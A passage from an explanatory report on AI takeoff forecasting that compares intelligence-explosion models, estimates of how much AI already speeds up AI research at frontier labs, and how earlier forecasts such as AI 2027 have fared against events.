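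Tadepalli describes the 49% as a share of draws from ranges he chose to span the published evidence, not as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The data are too noisy and too much about the past to support a precise probability, even if the model is right. The figure is also sensitive to his choice of weights. His baseline for efficiency growth averages four estimates, giving half the weight to the cost of running open models and a sixth to each of the others, including Gundlach's figure for gains that don't depend on scale. Equal weights would lower the efficiency return from 1.07 to 0.92. Dropping Gundlach's figure and splitting its weight equally between the other two training-based estimates would raise it to about 1.2.

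The periods don't match either, because Tadepalli measures staff growth mostly from late 2022 onward, while three of the four efficiency estimates cover about a decade. If the recent surge in hiring has not yet had its full effect on efficiency, the true return is higher than 1.07.

The model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, so experiments never become a bottleneck. Leaving out experiment compute is a larger omission and pushes the other way. Using Ho and Whitfill's growth rate for combined research input, and letting only the labour third of that input grow, would reduce the efficiency return from 1.07 to about 0.27. This reduction does not apply if labour can easily replace compute. Uncertainty about experiments could therefore change the answer more than anything in the simulation. The model also treats AI with better research judgement than any human as merely more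 efficient, which could understate the AI's contribution.

Efficiency progress is by far the most important unknown in the model. Learning its true rate would on average remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for learning all five other inputs together. The rest depends on how the inputs combine. An explosion occurs in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80% of draws, and this doesn't depend on exactly where either return stands relative to one. In this model, faster growth in time horizons is therefore weak evidence for an explosion by itself, because an explosion also requires a rapid fall in the cost of running AI at a given level of ability.

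### What would narrow the estimates

Companies already have much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much compute they have used to train models since 2024, which would improve estimates of algorithmic progress. They also ask companies to break down research spending into staff, experiments and running AI for research. Several years of that data would let economists measure total research input directly instead of counting papers or employees. On capability, Anthropic has rated how far AI has automated each of 378 categories of its own research work, but has published only totals. Publishing the rating for each category would let Tadepalli replace his assumption about task lengths with data from actual AI research.

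Data on past spending can't show whether labour can replace experiments, because wages, compute prices and the size of training runs all changed together. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover, and Whitfill and Wu plan their own randomised trials. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version in which AI replaces the human researchers. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

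Other experiments could retrain models with old and new data to measure how much "algorithmic" progress came from better data, or check whether methods that AI discovers in small runs still work in large ones. The second kind matters most at the scale of the largest models, where testing a method requires enough compute to train one, so only a few companies could do it.

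## Measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research

Returns to research determine what happens after AI has taken over AI research. Until then, the strength of the feedback depends on how much AI helps human researchers. Estimates range from a slight slowdown to a twelvefold speed-up, partly because they measure different things.

### From faster coding to faster progress

Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it four times as fast. A ten-day project with five days of coding then takes 5 + 5/4 = 6.25 days, so research goes 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, research would go only twice as fast.

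This assumes that every project still contains the same mix of work. Researchers would probably change the mix, because coding now takes less time relative to their other work. They might build a tool that wasn't worth the time before, or try five versions of an idea instead of one. If the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is one, researchers do best by still spending half their time on code, and they get 4^0.5 = 2 times as much done.

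Research speeds up by less than labour does, because faster researchers still have to share the same chips for experiments. If labour and compute contribute equally to research, again with an elasticity of one, 1.6 times as much labour makes algorithms improve √1.6, or about 1.3, times as fast. This ratio is the AI research progress multiplier. AI's overall capability speeds up even less, because part of the improvement (assumed to be half in the table) comes from training compute, which grows no faster than before.

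| What speeds up | Same mix of work | More code in each project |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 4 | 4 |
| Research labour | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| AI capability | 1.1 | 1.2 |

A fourfold uplift and a 10% increase in the pace of AI progress may therefore describe the same company. Two other popular figures, the number of lines of code and the share that AI writes, don't belong in the table because they don't measure how much time AI saves.

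### Trials with developers

In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

Because the study was randomised, it is unusually good evidence about cause and effect, but only for the AI tools of early 2025 and for people who needed little help with their own projects. A follow-up found that AI made developers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. METR (2026) considers this estimate too low because the developers who gain the most from AI are the least willing to join a study that may make them work without it.

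The bias can be large. Suppose half of all developers gain nothing from AI and the other half become three times as fast, so the average speed-up is 2. If everyone in the first group but only a quarter of the second takes part, the participants' average speed-up is 1.4.

Measuring the time developers spend on a task has also become harder. A developer can start an AI agent on one task and work on another while the agent runs, so the hours between starting and finishing the first task no longer measure the human work that went into it.

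### Asking the staff

Surveys avoid both problems by asking people to judge the effect for themselves. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's own staff gave higher figures. Todd (2026) reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that their median answer was 2 times with Claude Opus 4.6, with individual answers from 1.3 to 8. A later survey about Claude Mythos Preview gave a geometric mean of 4.

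Todd notes that such surveys can lean towards heavy users, and that an outside estimate by Ryan Greenblatt was only 1.6. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) also objected that the survey behind the report had a small sample, coarse questions and a framing that may have influenced the answers. It added that its earlier research had shown how badly people judge their own speed-up.

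Developers in the 2025 trial thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but the true figure was 0.84, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, a reported uplift of 4 would mean a true uplift of about 2.7. There is no particular reason to expect the same factor, though, since Anthropic's staff are different people using much better tools.

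People may also overestimate the speedup by counting time saved on tasks they wouldn't have done without AI. An engineer who has AI build a dashboard in ten minutes might report saving a day, but would probably never have built it without AI.

### Code counts and unsupervised work

Company records don't depend on anyone's impression of their own speed. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Neither figure can be converted into a speed-up, because AI may write the easy parts, its code may be longer than necessary, and people still have to decide what to build and check the result.

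Anthropic's figures on supervision are closer to the input that takeoff models require. The share of its R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If that share is measured by the human time the work used to take, and overseeing it now takes almost no time, people can concentrate on the other 74% and all the work gets done 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. For an overall labour uplift of 4, AI would also have to make people about three times as fast at the work they still do. That is possible, since most AI assistance happens under closer supervision. But Anthropic chose the categories and the standard for "high-level", and a change in either could account for part of the rise.

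Anthropic also compared its AI's and its researchers' decisions about what to do next in a research project. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. The share must have started below 1%, so the growth rate makes the change seem larger than it was, but the company was clearly willing to take chips away from other research.

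### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outsiders can skip all these steps if they can see whether a company's AI is improving faster than it used to. METR tried this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, compute, headcount and AI use, as described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

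The public part of their case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The score rises by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards, according to the chart reproduced in a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR estimates that the later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

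When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the acceleration never happened. All these figures also describe tasks with clear goals and checkable answers, where AI progress has been fastest.

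Much of the evidence comes from models the public has never used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace, but the internal models released or disclosed since then are not. As Anthropic added these models, its published estimates rose from at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in a later document.

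In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

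Showing that AI caused the acceleration is harder, because there is no version of Anthropic without AI to compare against. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the assessors were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but Anthropic redacted their reasons. The assessors thought other factors had probably mattered in late 2025, so the guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, which the AI Futures Project used to get its figure of 1.7, applies only to October 2026. If the true acceleration is 1.4, the same 80% gives only 1.3, the top of the range Greenblatt had expected for 2026.

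### How much faster must the researchers be?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards through the opening example. If algorithms normally account for half to two thirds of AI progress, and training compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. She widens this range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and its cause. If labour and compute for experiments contribute equally, the uplift to labour must be the square of the algorithmic speedup, or 4 to 9 times.

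She then raises her figure to about 10 to account for diminishing returns. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Her figure is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report for their internal models. A tenfold uplift here means each researcher does ten days of thinking and typing in one day, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers.

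The match between 10 and 12 is weaker support than it looks, because the calculation can produce a very wide range of results. The table gives the labour uplift needed, before accounting for diminishing returns, if algorithms account for half of normal progress. The last column uses a labour share of one third because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model.

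| AI's effect on overall progress | Labour is half of research input | Labour is a third |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 1.7 | 5.8 | 14 |
| 2.0 | 9 | 27 |

Almost any figure the staff reported would fit somewhere in this table, but the table suggests that a labour uplift below 2 is hard to reconcile with even the lower reading of METR's results, unless labour matters more to research than under either column's assumption.

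### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

A large speed-up doesn't show that AI progress would keep accelerating if the company stopped adding chips and people. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues estimated how far the feedback was from that point. They multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates by itself if the product exceeds one:

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

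They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index and put the third quantity at 6.5, so 1% more algorithmic efficiency adds 0.065 points to the index and a tenfold improvement adds 15. They set the return to research at 1, so 1% more research effort eventually produces 1% more efficiency. To complete the loop, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by at least 1%, which is about 15% per point (1/6.5 = 0.154). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

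To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have reported a fourfold uplift. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9% per point. The uplift would have had to be about twelvefold to average the threshold rate. They conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, but they expect the gain per point to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

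Each input is open to question.

The 9% figure combines a fourfold uplift from a survey about Mythos Preview with the 16 points for Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues themselves think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It also covers only labour, which is one part of research effort. If labour is half of that effort, effort merely doubled, and the gain is about 4% per point. On the other hand, the condition depends on the gain from the latest point, which can't be inferred well from an average over all 16.

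The value of 1 for the return to research assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple each year. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the highest published estimate, the return would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below the 9%. But at 6.5, tenfold growth in efficiency and the usual four- to fivefold growth in training compute would together add about 25 points a year. The index was rising by about 15 points a year, much closer to the 17 that a tripling implies. The value of 1 could also be too high, because the calculation leaves out the compute that runs AI researchers. Nobody outside the companies knows its share of spending, but counting it would make research inputs grow faster, which would lower the return and raise the threshold.

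**The 6.5 figure** comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute, and it applies to algorithms only if better algorithms and more compute are interchangeable. If algorithmic gains depend on larger training runs, as Gundlach's experiments suggest, better algorithms would add less when the stock of chips is fixed. Halving the figure would double the threshold to 31%.

Later data don't yet show the gain per point rising. If the staff's uplift went from 4 in April to 12 in October while Anthropic's index grew by 29 points a year, the uplift tripled over roughly 15 points, or about 8% per point. This estimate compares a formal survey with informal reports, so we can't use it to rule out a rise.

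A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably while the company keeps growing. At 9% per point, the product of the three quantities is about 0.56, so each improvement leads to another a little over half as large. Hiring that would have raised algorithmic efficiency by 10% without AI would eventually raise it by about 23%. In October 2026, Anthropic's models could therefore have been improving twice as fast as before, even though the loop would have faded without new chips and staff.

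## From AGI to superintelligence: estimates compared and explained

An AI that does all of a company's research, or all the mental work in the economy, could still be well short of superintelligence. Forecasters' central estimates of the time from there to superintelligence range from under a year to five years. Much of that spread comes from which milestone they count from and what they assume about chips.

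| Estimate | From → to | Median | Range or probabilities | Does AI speed up chipmaking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model, 2023 | 20% → 100% of cognitive tasks | 2.9 years | 0.8 to 12.5 years (10th to 90th percentile) | Yes |
| Davidson, 2023 | 100% of cognitive tasks → clearly superhuman AI | Under 1 year | | Yes |
| AI 2027 takeoff forecast, April 2025 | Superhuman coder → superintelligence | About 1 year | Last step alone: 1.5 days to 1,700 years | No, chips fixed |
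| AI Futures Model, Lifland's inputs, December 2025 | Automated Coder → superintelligence | 5 years | 26% under 1 year, 43% under 3 | No, but compute grows |
| Lifland's own view, December 2025 | Same | 2 years | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 | Yes, by judgement |
| Kokotajlo's own view, December 2025 | Same | 1.5 years | | Yes, by judgement |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated Coder → superhuman AI researcher | 13 months between median dates | | No |
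| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder → top-expert-dominating AI | Under 5 years | At least 25% under 2 years, 75% under 10 | Yes, by judgement |
| All authors, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher → top-expert-dominating AI | | At least 35% to 65% under 14 months | |

The AI 2027 forecast has an enormous range because nobody knows how long humans would take to complete the last step without AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for that human-only time is 2.4 years to a million years. At the forecast's central AI speed-ups, the range becomes 1.5 days to about 1,700 years.

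Halstead's figures follow from a manual adjustment. The AI Futures Model leaves out AI's effect on chipmaking, so he capped each simulated takeoff at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with a 25% chance of each. At least half of his takeoffs therefore finish within five years, regardless of the model's equations.

The November entry is a lower bound, based on the 35% to 65% chance that Lifland and colleagues give to top-expert-dominating AI arriving before 2028. Such an AI can also do the work of the best AI researchers, so if it arrives by then, both milestones fall within the 14 months between the forecast and the end of 2027. Their update also uses a toy model by Davidson, which puts superintelligence about a year away if a software intelligence explosion happens. That year is counted from the present, so it doesn't measure the time between milestones.

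### Putting the estimates on a common footing

Estimates that begin at the Automated Coder include the time AI takes to acquire research taste. The older forecasts are closer together when that stage is left out. In the 2025 calculation, the steps after the superhuman AI researcher take 0.46 years, or five and a half months. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Davidson expected significantly superhuman AI within a year of AI that could do all human jobs. The starting points still differ, because a superhuman AI researcher may know little about medicine or law, but in both forecasts the last stage takes less than a year.

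Subtracting one median date from another is a less reliable way to estimate the time between milestones. In August, according to Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 for the Automated Coder and the end of 2028 for the superhuman researcher. Those dates are 13 months apart, but his median for the wait between them could be quite different. For example, if the coder is equally likely to arrive in 2027, 2029 or 2031, and the researcher follows after five years, one year and one year respectively, the median dates are 2029 and 2032, three years apart, but the median wait is one year.

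A bigger problem is that the estimates use different units. The 2025 forecast adds up to 118 years of research by people alone, while Davidson and Houlden's simulation counts years of AI progress at recent rates. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the first unit measures how long a company's staff would need if it stopped growing and had no help from the new AI. Real companies keep hiring, so they would need less time. If research staff has been growing 2.36-fold a year, all the company's past research equals about 1.2 years of work at its current size. Another 118 years at that size would multiply its cumulative research by about 100. If the staff kept growing at the same rate, the company would reach that total in 5.4 years, or in eight years with λ at 0.6.

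Since Davidson and Houlden attribute half of AI progress to software, those five to eight years of software progress equal roughly three or four years of overall AI progress. Their simulation gave a 57% chance of at least three years' progress within one year. The two forecasts are therefore much closer on speed than they appear from the figures 118 and 3. This conversion ignores growth in compute for experiments and any ceiling on software, so it shows only that the gap between the figures comes mostly from their different units.

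I would not infer the arrival of superintelligence from GDP. Enough copies of a human-level AI can double world output every few months, and superintelligence can exist before anyone has built the factories that would raise output. GATE has no superintelligence milestone. Its automation ends when AI can do every task people do today, which happens in 2034 with the model's median inputs, according to the AI Futures Project. The project adds that the developers of GATE and the Full Takeoff Model don't claim to model well what happens after AI research is fully automated.

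The pace of progress before takeoff is weak evidence about the pace during it. Lifland and Kokotajlo found events moving at 65% of the speed in *AI 2027* and calculated that, if that ratio held, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But the pace during takeoff depends on how strongly AI research feeds back on itself, whereas earlier progress depended mostly on people and chips.

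### How modellers test their inputs

The simplest sensitivity test changes one input and holds the others at their central values. In December 2025, Kokotajlo assumed that the doubling time for time horizons stays constant instead of shrinking, and the projected date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. When he also used the recent doubling time of about four months, the date became 2030. Testing each input alone would not have shown how much the length of the doubling time matters once it is assumed constant.

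Monte Carlo simulation avoids this by varying all the inputs at once, but the modeller has to decide which ones should be correlated. METR's simpler model mostly draws its parameters independently. The AI Futures Model links how fast AI's coding improves to how fast its research taste improves, so early automation tends to come with a fast takeoff. The AI Futures Project reports that taste alone produces an acceleration at least as sharp as the 2025 forecast's in 17% of all simulations, but in 35% of those where the superhuman coder arrives in 2027. Kokotajlo isn't sure the link is right, because if automation comes late, companies will have accumulated vast amounts of compute by then, and takeoff could be extremely fast.

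A third method divides the variance of the results among the inputs. An input's share is the fraction by which the variance would fall, on average, if someone learned that input's true value:

share of X = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

Y is the result, such as the length of takeoff, and E[Y | X] is its average for a given value of X. Tadepalli used this method to find that the rate of efficiency progress matters most in his model. The inputs' shares of the variance need not add up to one, because some of it comes from combinations of inputs.

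### The gap and the growth of compute

Epoch AI published an analysis of which parameters matter most in the Full Takeoff Model, but called the analysis superficial. Two Monte Carlo runs of the model are more informative about the most important input, the training requirement for full automation. Lowering only that requirement shortened the median takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7.

For the other inputs, a simplified version of Davidson's calculation gives a sense of scale. Let L be the years it would take to go from 20% to 100% of tasks without automation, which is the effective compute gap divided by the annual growth of effective compute. Suppose research goes 1/(1−f)^k times as fast when AI can do a fraction f of the tasks, and effective compute speeds up equally. The crossing then takes

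L × 0.8^k / (k + 1)

In the starting case, the gap is 4 OOMs, effective compute grows by 0.5 OOMs a year before any speed-up, and AI only matches people, so k is 1. The table changes one input at a time:

| Change | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 3.2 |
| Gap of 1 OOM | 0.8 |
| Gap of 8 OOMs | 6.4 |
| Compute grows 1 OOM a year | 1.6 |
| Compute grows 0.25 OOMs a year | 6.4 |
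| Lower returns to extra researchers (λ = 0.5) | 4.8 |
| Unlimited AI labour, σ = 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited AI labour, σ = 2/3 | 1.0 |

The gap has the largest effect on the estimate, since Davidson considered anything from 1 to 8 orders of magnitude plausible. The narrow gap, fast compute growth and unlimited labour at σ = 2/3 give an estimate of seven weeks. The wide gap, slow compute growth and AI that only matches people give almost 13 years.

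GATE's growth rates also depend more on how quickly AI takes over tasks, and therefore on how much the planner spends, than on substitution. In the earlier example, slower automation cut growth to one-seventh of its original rate, while the strongest bottleneck only halved it.

### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The shape of the time-horizon trend can move the date of the Automated Coder by decades, but the time from then to superintelligence depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows.

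Coding matters less by then because its effect on research speed reaches a limit early, while the effect of research taste does not. Lifland recalled on the AXRP podcast that even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only about 15-fold in the model. The forecasters' 90% range for that limit is 2 to about 200.

Two numbers determine whether better research taste can keep progress accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. M is how many OOMs of research taste the company gains from each OOM of software efficiency. β is how many OOMs of accumulated research each OOM of efficiency requires. Progress accelerates if M exceeds β. Each doubling of research speed takes 2^(β/M − 1) times as long as the one before. Lifland's December inputs give a ratio of 1.2, which means M was 79% of β.

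M combines the speed at which AI's taste improves (the slope) with a top researcher's advantage over a median one (the multiple). In August 2026, after early results from a new test of research taste, Lifland raised his slope from 2.1 to 2.3 and his multiple from 3.7 to 4. Halstead used 2.69 and 4.35, and Kokotajlo 3 and 4. M is proportional to the slope times the logarithm of the multiple, which gives the following results if β stays at Lifland's December value:

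| Taste inputs | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Ten doublings, if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 1.20 | 26 months |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 1.06 | 13 months |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 0.92 | 7 months |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 0.89 | 6 months |

Lifland's fairly small revision halves the time. His new M is below the threshold, while Kokotajlo's, which is only 30% higher, is above it.

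The threshold matters less when compute is growing. With M at 79% of β, one OOM of additional chips improves taste enough to add 0.79 OOMs of software in the long run. That software improves taste further, which adds another 0.63 OOMs, then 0.50, and so on, totaling 3.8 OOMs. At Lifland's August values, the total is 11 OOMs. A company just below the threshold can therefore progress very quickly while it keeps adding chips. This fits the AI Futures Project's finding that very fast and very slow takeoffs are both less likely in the new model than in the 2025 forecast, which held compute fixed.

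Feedback through hardware matters mainly for slower takeoffs. The model gives a 43% chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder. Lifland raised this to 60%, largely because AI would also speed up chip research, chip production and the rest of the economy. He raised the one-year chance by only four percentage points, since factories take time to build.

Retraining mostly affects the fastest takeoffs. Davidson expected it to lengthen a typical acceleration by about 20%. Halstead also allowed for unforeseen slow steps by giving a quarter of his simulated takeoffs a minimum length of six months, which rules out a three-month takeoff in those simulations but doesn't affect a five-year one.

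### Ranges and equations

An input's importance in these analyses depends on how uncertain the modeller says it is. Suppose a forecaster models the time to superintelligence as a distance divided by a speed, and thinks the distance could be off by a factor of ten in either direction and the speed by a factor of three. On a logarithmic scale, distance accounts for 81% of the variance in the result. A second forecaster is equally uncertain about speed but thinks the distance could be off only by a factor of two. Distance then accounts for 28% of the variance, and speed is the more important input.

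New inputs can also move a model's central forecast by years. The AI Futures Project reports that updating the Full Takeoff Model with recent data on compute and algorithms, without changing its equations, moves its median date for AGI from about 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Kokotajlo argued in December 2025 that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about parameter values. The change from the 2025 forecast to the AI Futures Model supports this less than it seems to. The new model has a different structure and a much longer median, but the project attributes most of the model's weaker feedback to a lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves, a parameter that the new structure made explicit.

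Two disagreements are large enough to change an estimate from months to decades. The first is whether M exceeds β, especially if the supply of chips stops growing. If the first doubling of research speed takes six months, ten doublings take about three years with Kokotajlo's taste inputs and about 13 with Lifland's from December, not counting any further slowdown from a ceiling on software. The second is how much research lies between the best human abilities and superintelligence. Lifland told AXRP that the biggest weakness of the 2025 method was that it's hard to know how to ask anyone how long people would take on their own. Those estimates range from 2.4 years to a million, and better equations wouldn't narrow them.

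## Model forecasts checked against events since 2023

Nobody can score a forecast of how long takeoff lasts until takeoff has happened. In September 2026, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic was preparing to release, could fully automate AI research. But takeoff models also make predictions about earlier years, such as how fast compute grows and algorithms improve, what AI can do by a given date, and how much it speeds up researchers before it replaces them. The first two mainly test the models' dates. Only the speed-up of researchers provides much evidence about the feedback that would make takeoff fast or slow.

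### The Full Takeoff Model's inputs

Davidson's 2023 inputs grew too slowly. In the median results of his simulation, software efficiency still took 2.9 years to double around 2033. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold annual gain, or a doubling about every eight months. Davidson expected effective compute to grow by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first and 0.4 later. Combining a threefold annual gain in algorithms with the usual four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute gives about 1.1 orders of magnitude a year.

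When the AI Futures Project updated both inputs, the model's median date for AGI moved about ten years earlier. A rough calculation with Davidson's own thresholds (10^32 operations for 20% of cognitive tasks and 10^36 for all of them) gives a shift of the same size. Both columns assume that the largest training run at the start of 2025 used 5 × 10^25 operations, which is GATE's starting value.

| | Inputs close to those of 2023 | Later estimates |
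|---|---|---|
| Software gain, 2020 to 2025 | 4-fold | 243-fold |
| Largest run, in operations with 2020 algorithms | 10^26.3 | 10^28.1 |
| Growth before AI helps, OOMs a year | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| AI can do 20% of tasks | Mid-2036 | Mid-2028 |
| AI can do all tasks | Late 2039 | Early 2030 |

The newer inputs also cut the length of takeoff from 3.2 years to 1.5, because the same four OOMs take less time to cross.

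The training requirement is harder to check, since nobody can measure it until an AI meets it. On the later estimates, the largest runs of late 2026 would be worth between 10^29 and 10^30.4 operations, depending on whether they have grown since 2025. That is well below the 10^32 at which Davidson expected AI to do perhaps 40% of the tasks in AI research. Yet by August, AI was completing 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision. Either Davidson's requirement is too high or algorithms have improved more than threefold a year. Either would explain AI reaching this level by August, but faster algorithmic progress would also shorten the takeoff from 20% to 100%, which a lower requirement would not necessarily do.

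The model's central variable has a further problem. Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed in February 2026, with very wide uncertainty, that no company had yet done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year before. If they were right, the largest run's effective compute grew only through software in 2025, while AI's abilities improved faster than before. Companies were putting compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, and into letting models think for longer. A modeller can count those gains as algorithmic efficiency, but the term then covers any progress that the training runs don't explain.

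### Grading AI 2027

The *AI 2027* scenario is easier to check because it contains many dated numbers. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025 by speed, where 1 means that events kept to the scenario's schedule and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. For example, the scenario predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value by October, six months after publication, or at about a third of the predicted speed.

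| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| The same, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

In February the project put the overall pace at roughly 65%, and it later raised this to between 70% and 90%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

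These percentages depend heavily on the averaging method. The February figure averages over prediction categories. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, so a different average would have raised the February score as much as it rose by August. The August regrading also dropped some predictions whose dates had passed, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which the scenario had done badly. Its higher figure is therefore weak evidence that events had caught up with the scenario.

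The average also hides what matters most for takeoff, how much AI speeds up AI research. In February this speed-up was only 17% of the predicted level. According to a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, the forecasters had set their starting point too high, before METR's trial found that AI slowed programmers down, and the grade was arguably too harsh. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that a 1.7-fold speed-up put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Some of that reversal is real progress, but the February and November estimates rely on very different kinds of evidence.

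*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* raises the more basic objection that benchmarks can rank AI systems but can't show how much better one is than another, so a percentage of the predicted pace may have no clear meaning. Comparing predicted and actual dates, as with the $500 billion valuation, avoids this problem. The problem remains for SWE-bench, because saying that AI had covered a fifth of the distance from 72% to 85% assumes that every point is equally hard to gain.

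Outside the benchmarks, the clearest misses concern people and governments. In the scenario, by mid-2026 China had merged its AI projects and given them priority for chips, and the leading American company was secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. The forecasters found no sign of the merger and doubted that OpenAI or Anthropic were secure even against current AI agents. They called their forecast of public attention to AI their biggest error, because the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no rise.

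Forecasters who grade themselves choose the measures, how to average them and which misses to excuse. The AI 2027 forecasters nevertheless graded their scenario more strictly than at least one outsider did. *Checking in on AI-2027* found in autumn 2025 that the scenario's predictions for August had come true by the end of September, or at about 83% of the predicted pace. Fixing the grading rules beforehand is a better safeguard. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, and lists the evidence that would change each verdict. It rates three major predictions as on track, one as wrong, and four as open or too early to judge.

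### A faster trend in time horizons

METR's time horizons provide the longest record of what AI can do. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour on the older tasks in March 2025.

A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons* had found the same rate early in 2026, up from about threefold a year before 2024. It had predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute, but growth hadn't slowed by November.

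Models fitted to older data therefore give later dates. In April 2025, Lifland's required time horizon of ten working years was 16.3 doublings away. AI would reach it in September 2034 at METR's original doubling time of seven months, in April 2031 at the 4.5 months that Lifland and Jurkovic chose, and in early 2030 at 3.6 months.

The new figure doesn't show whether doubling times keep shrinking. The forecasters' disputed curve, which assumes they do, has 5.6 doublings in the twenty months after March 2025, an average of one every 3.6 months. A steady doubling time of 3.6 months gives the same total. By December 2028, however, the forecasters' curve reaches an infinite horizon, while the steady trend reaches about nine working months.

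The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size equals only about four months of progress at the current pace. A larger danger is that METR may have recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would distort the trend. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

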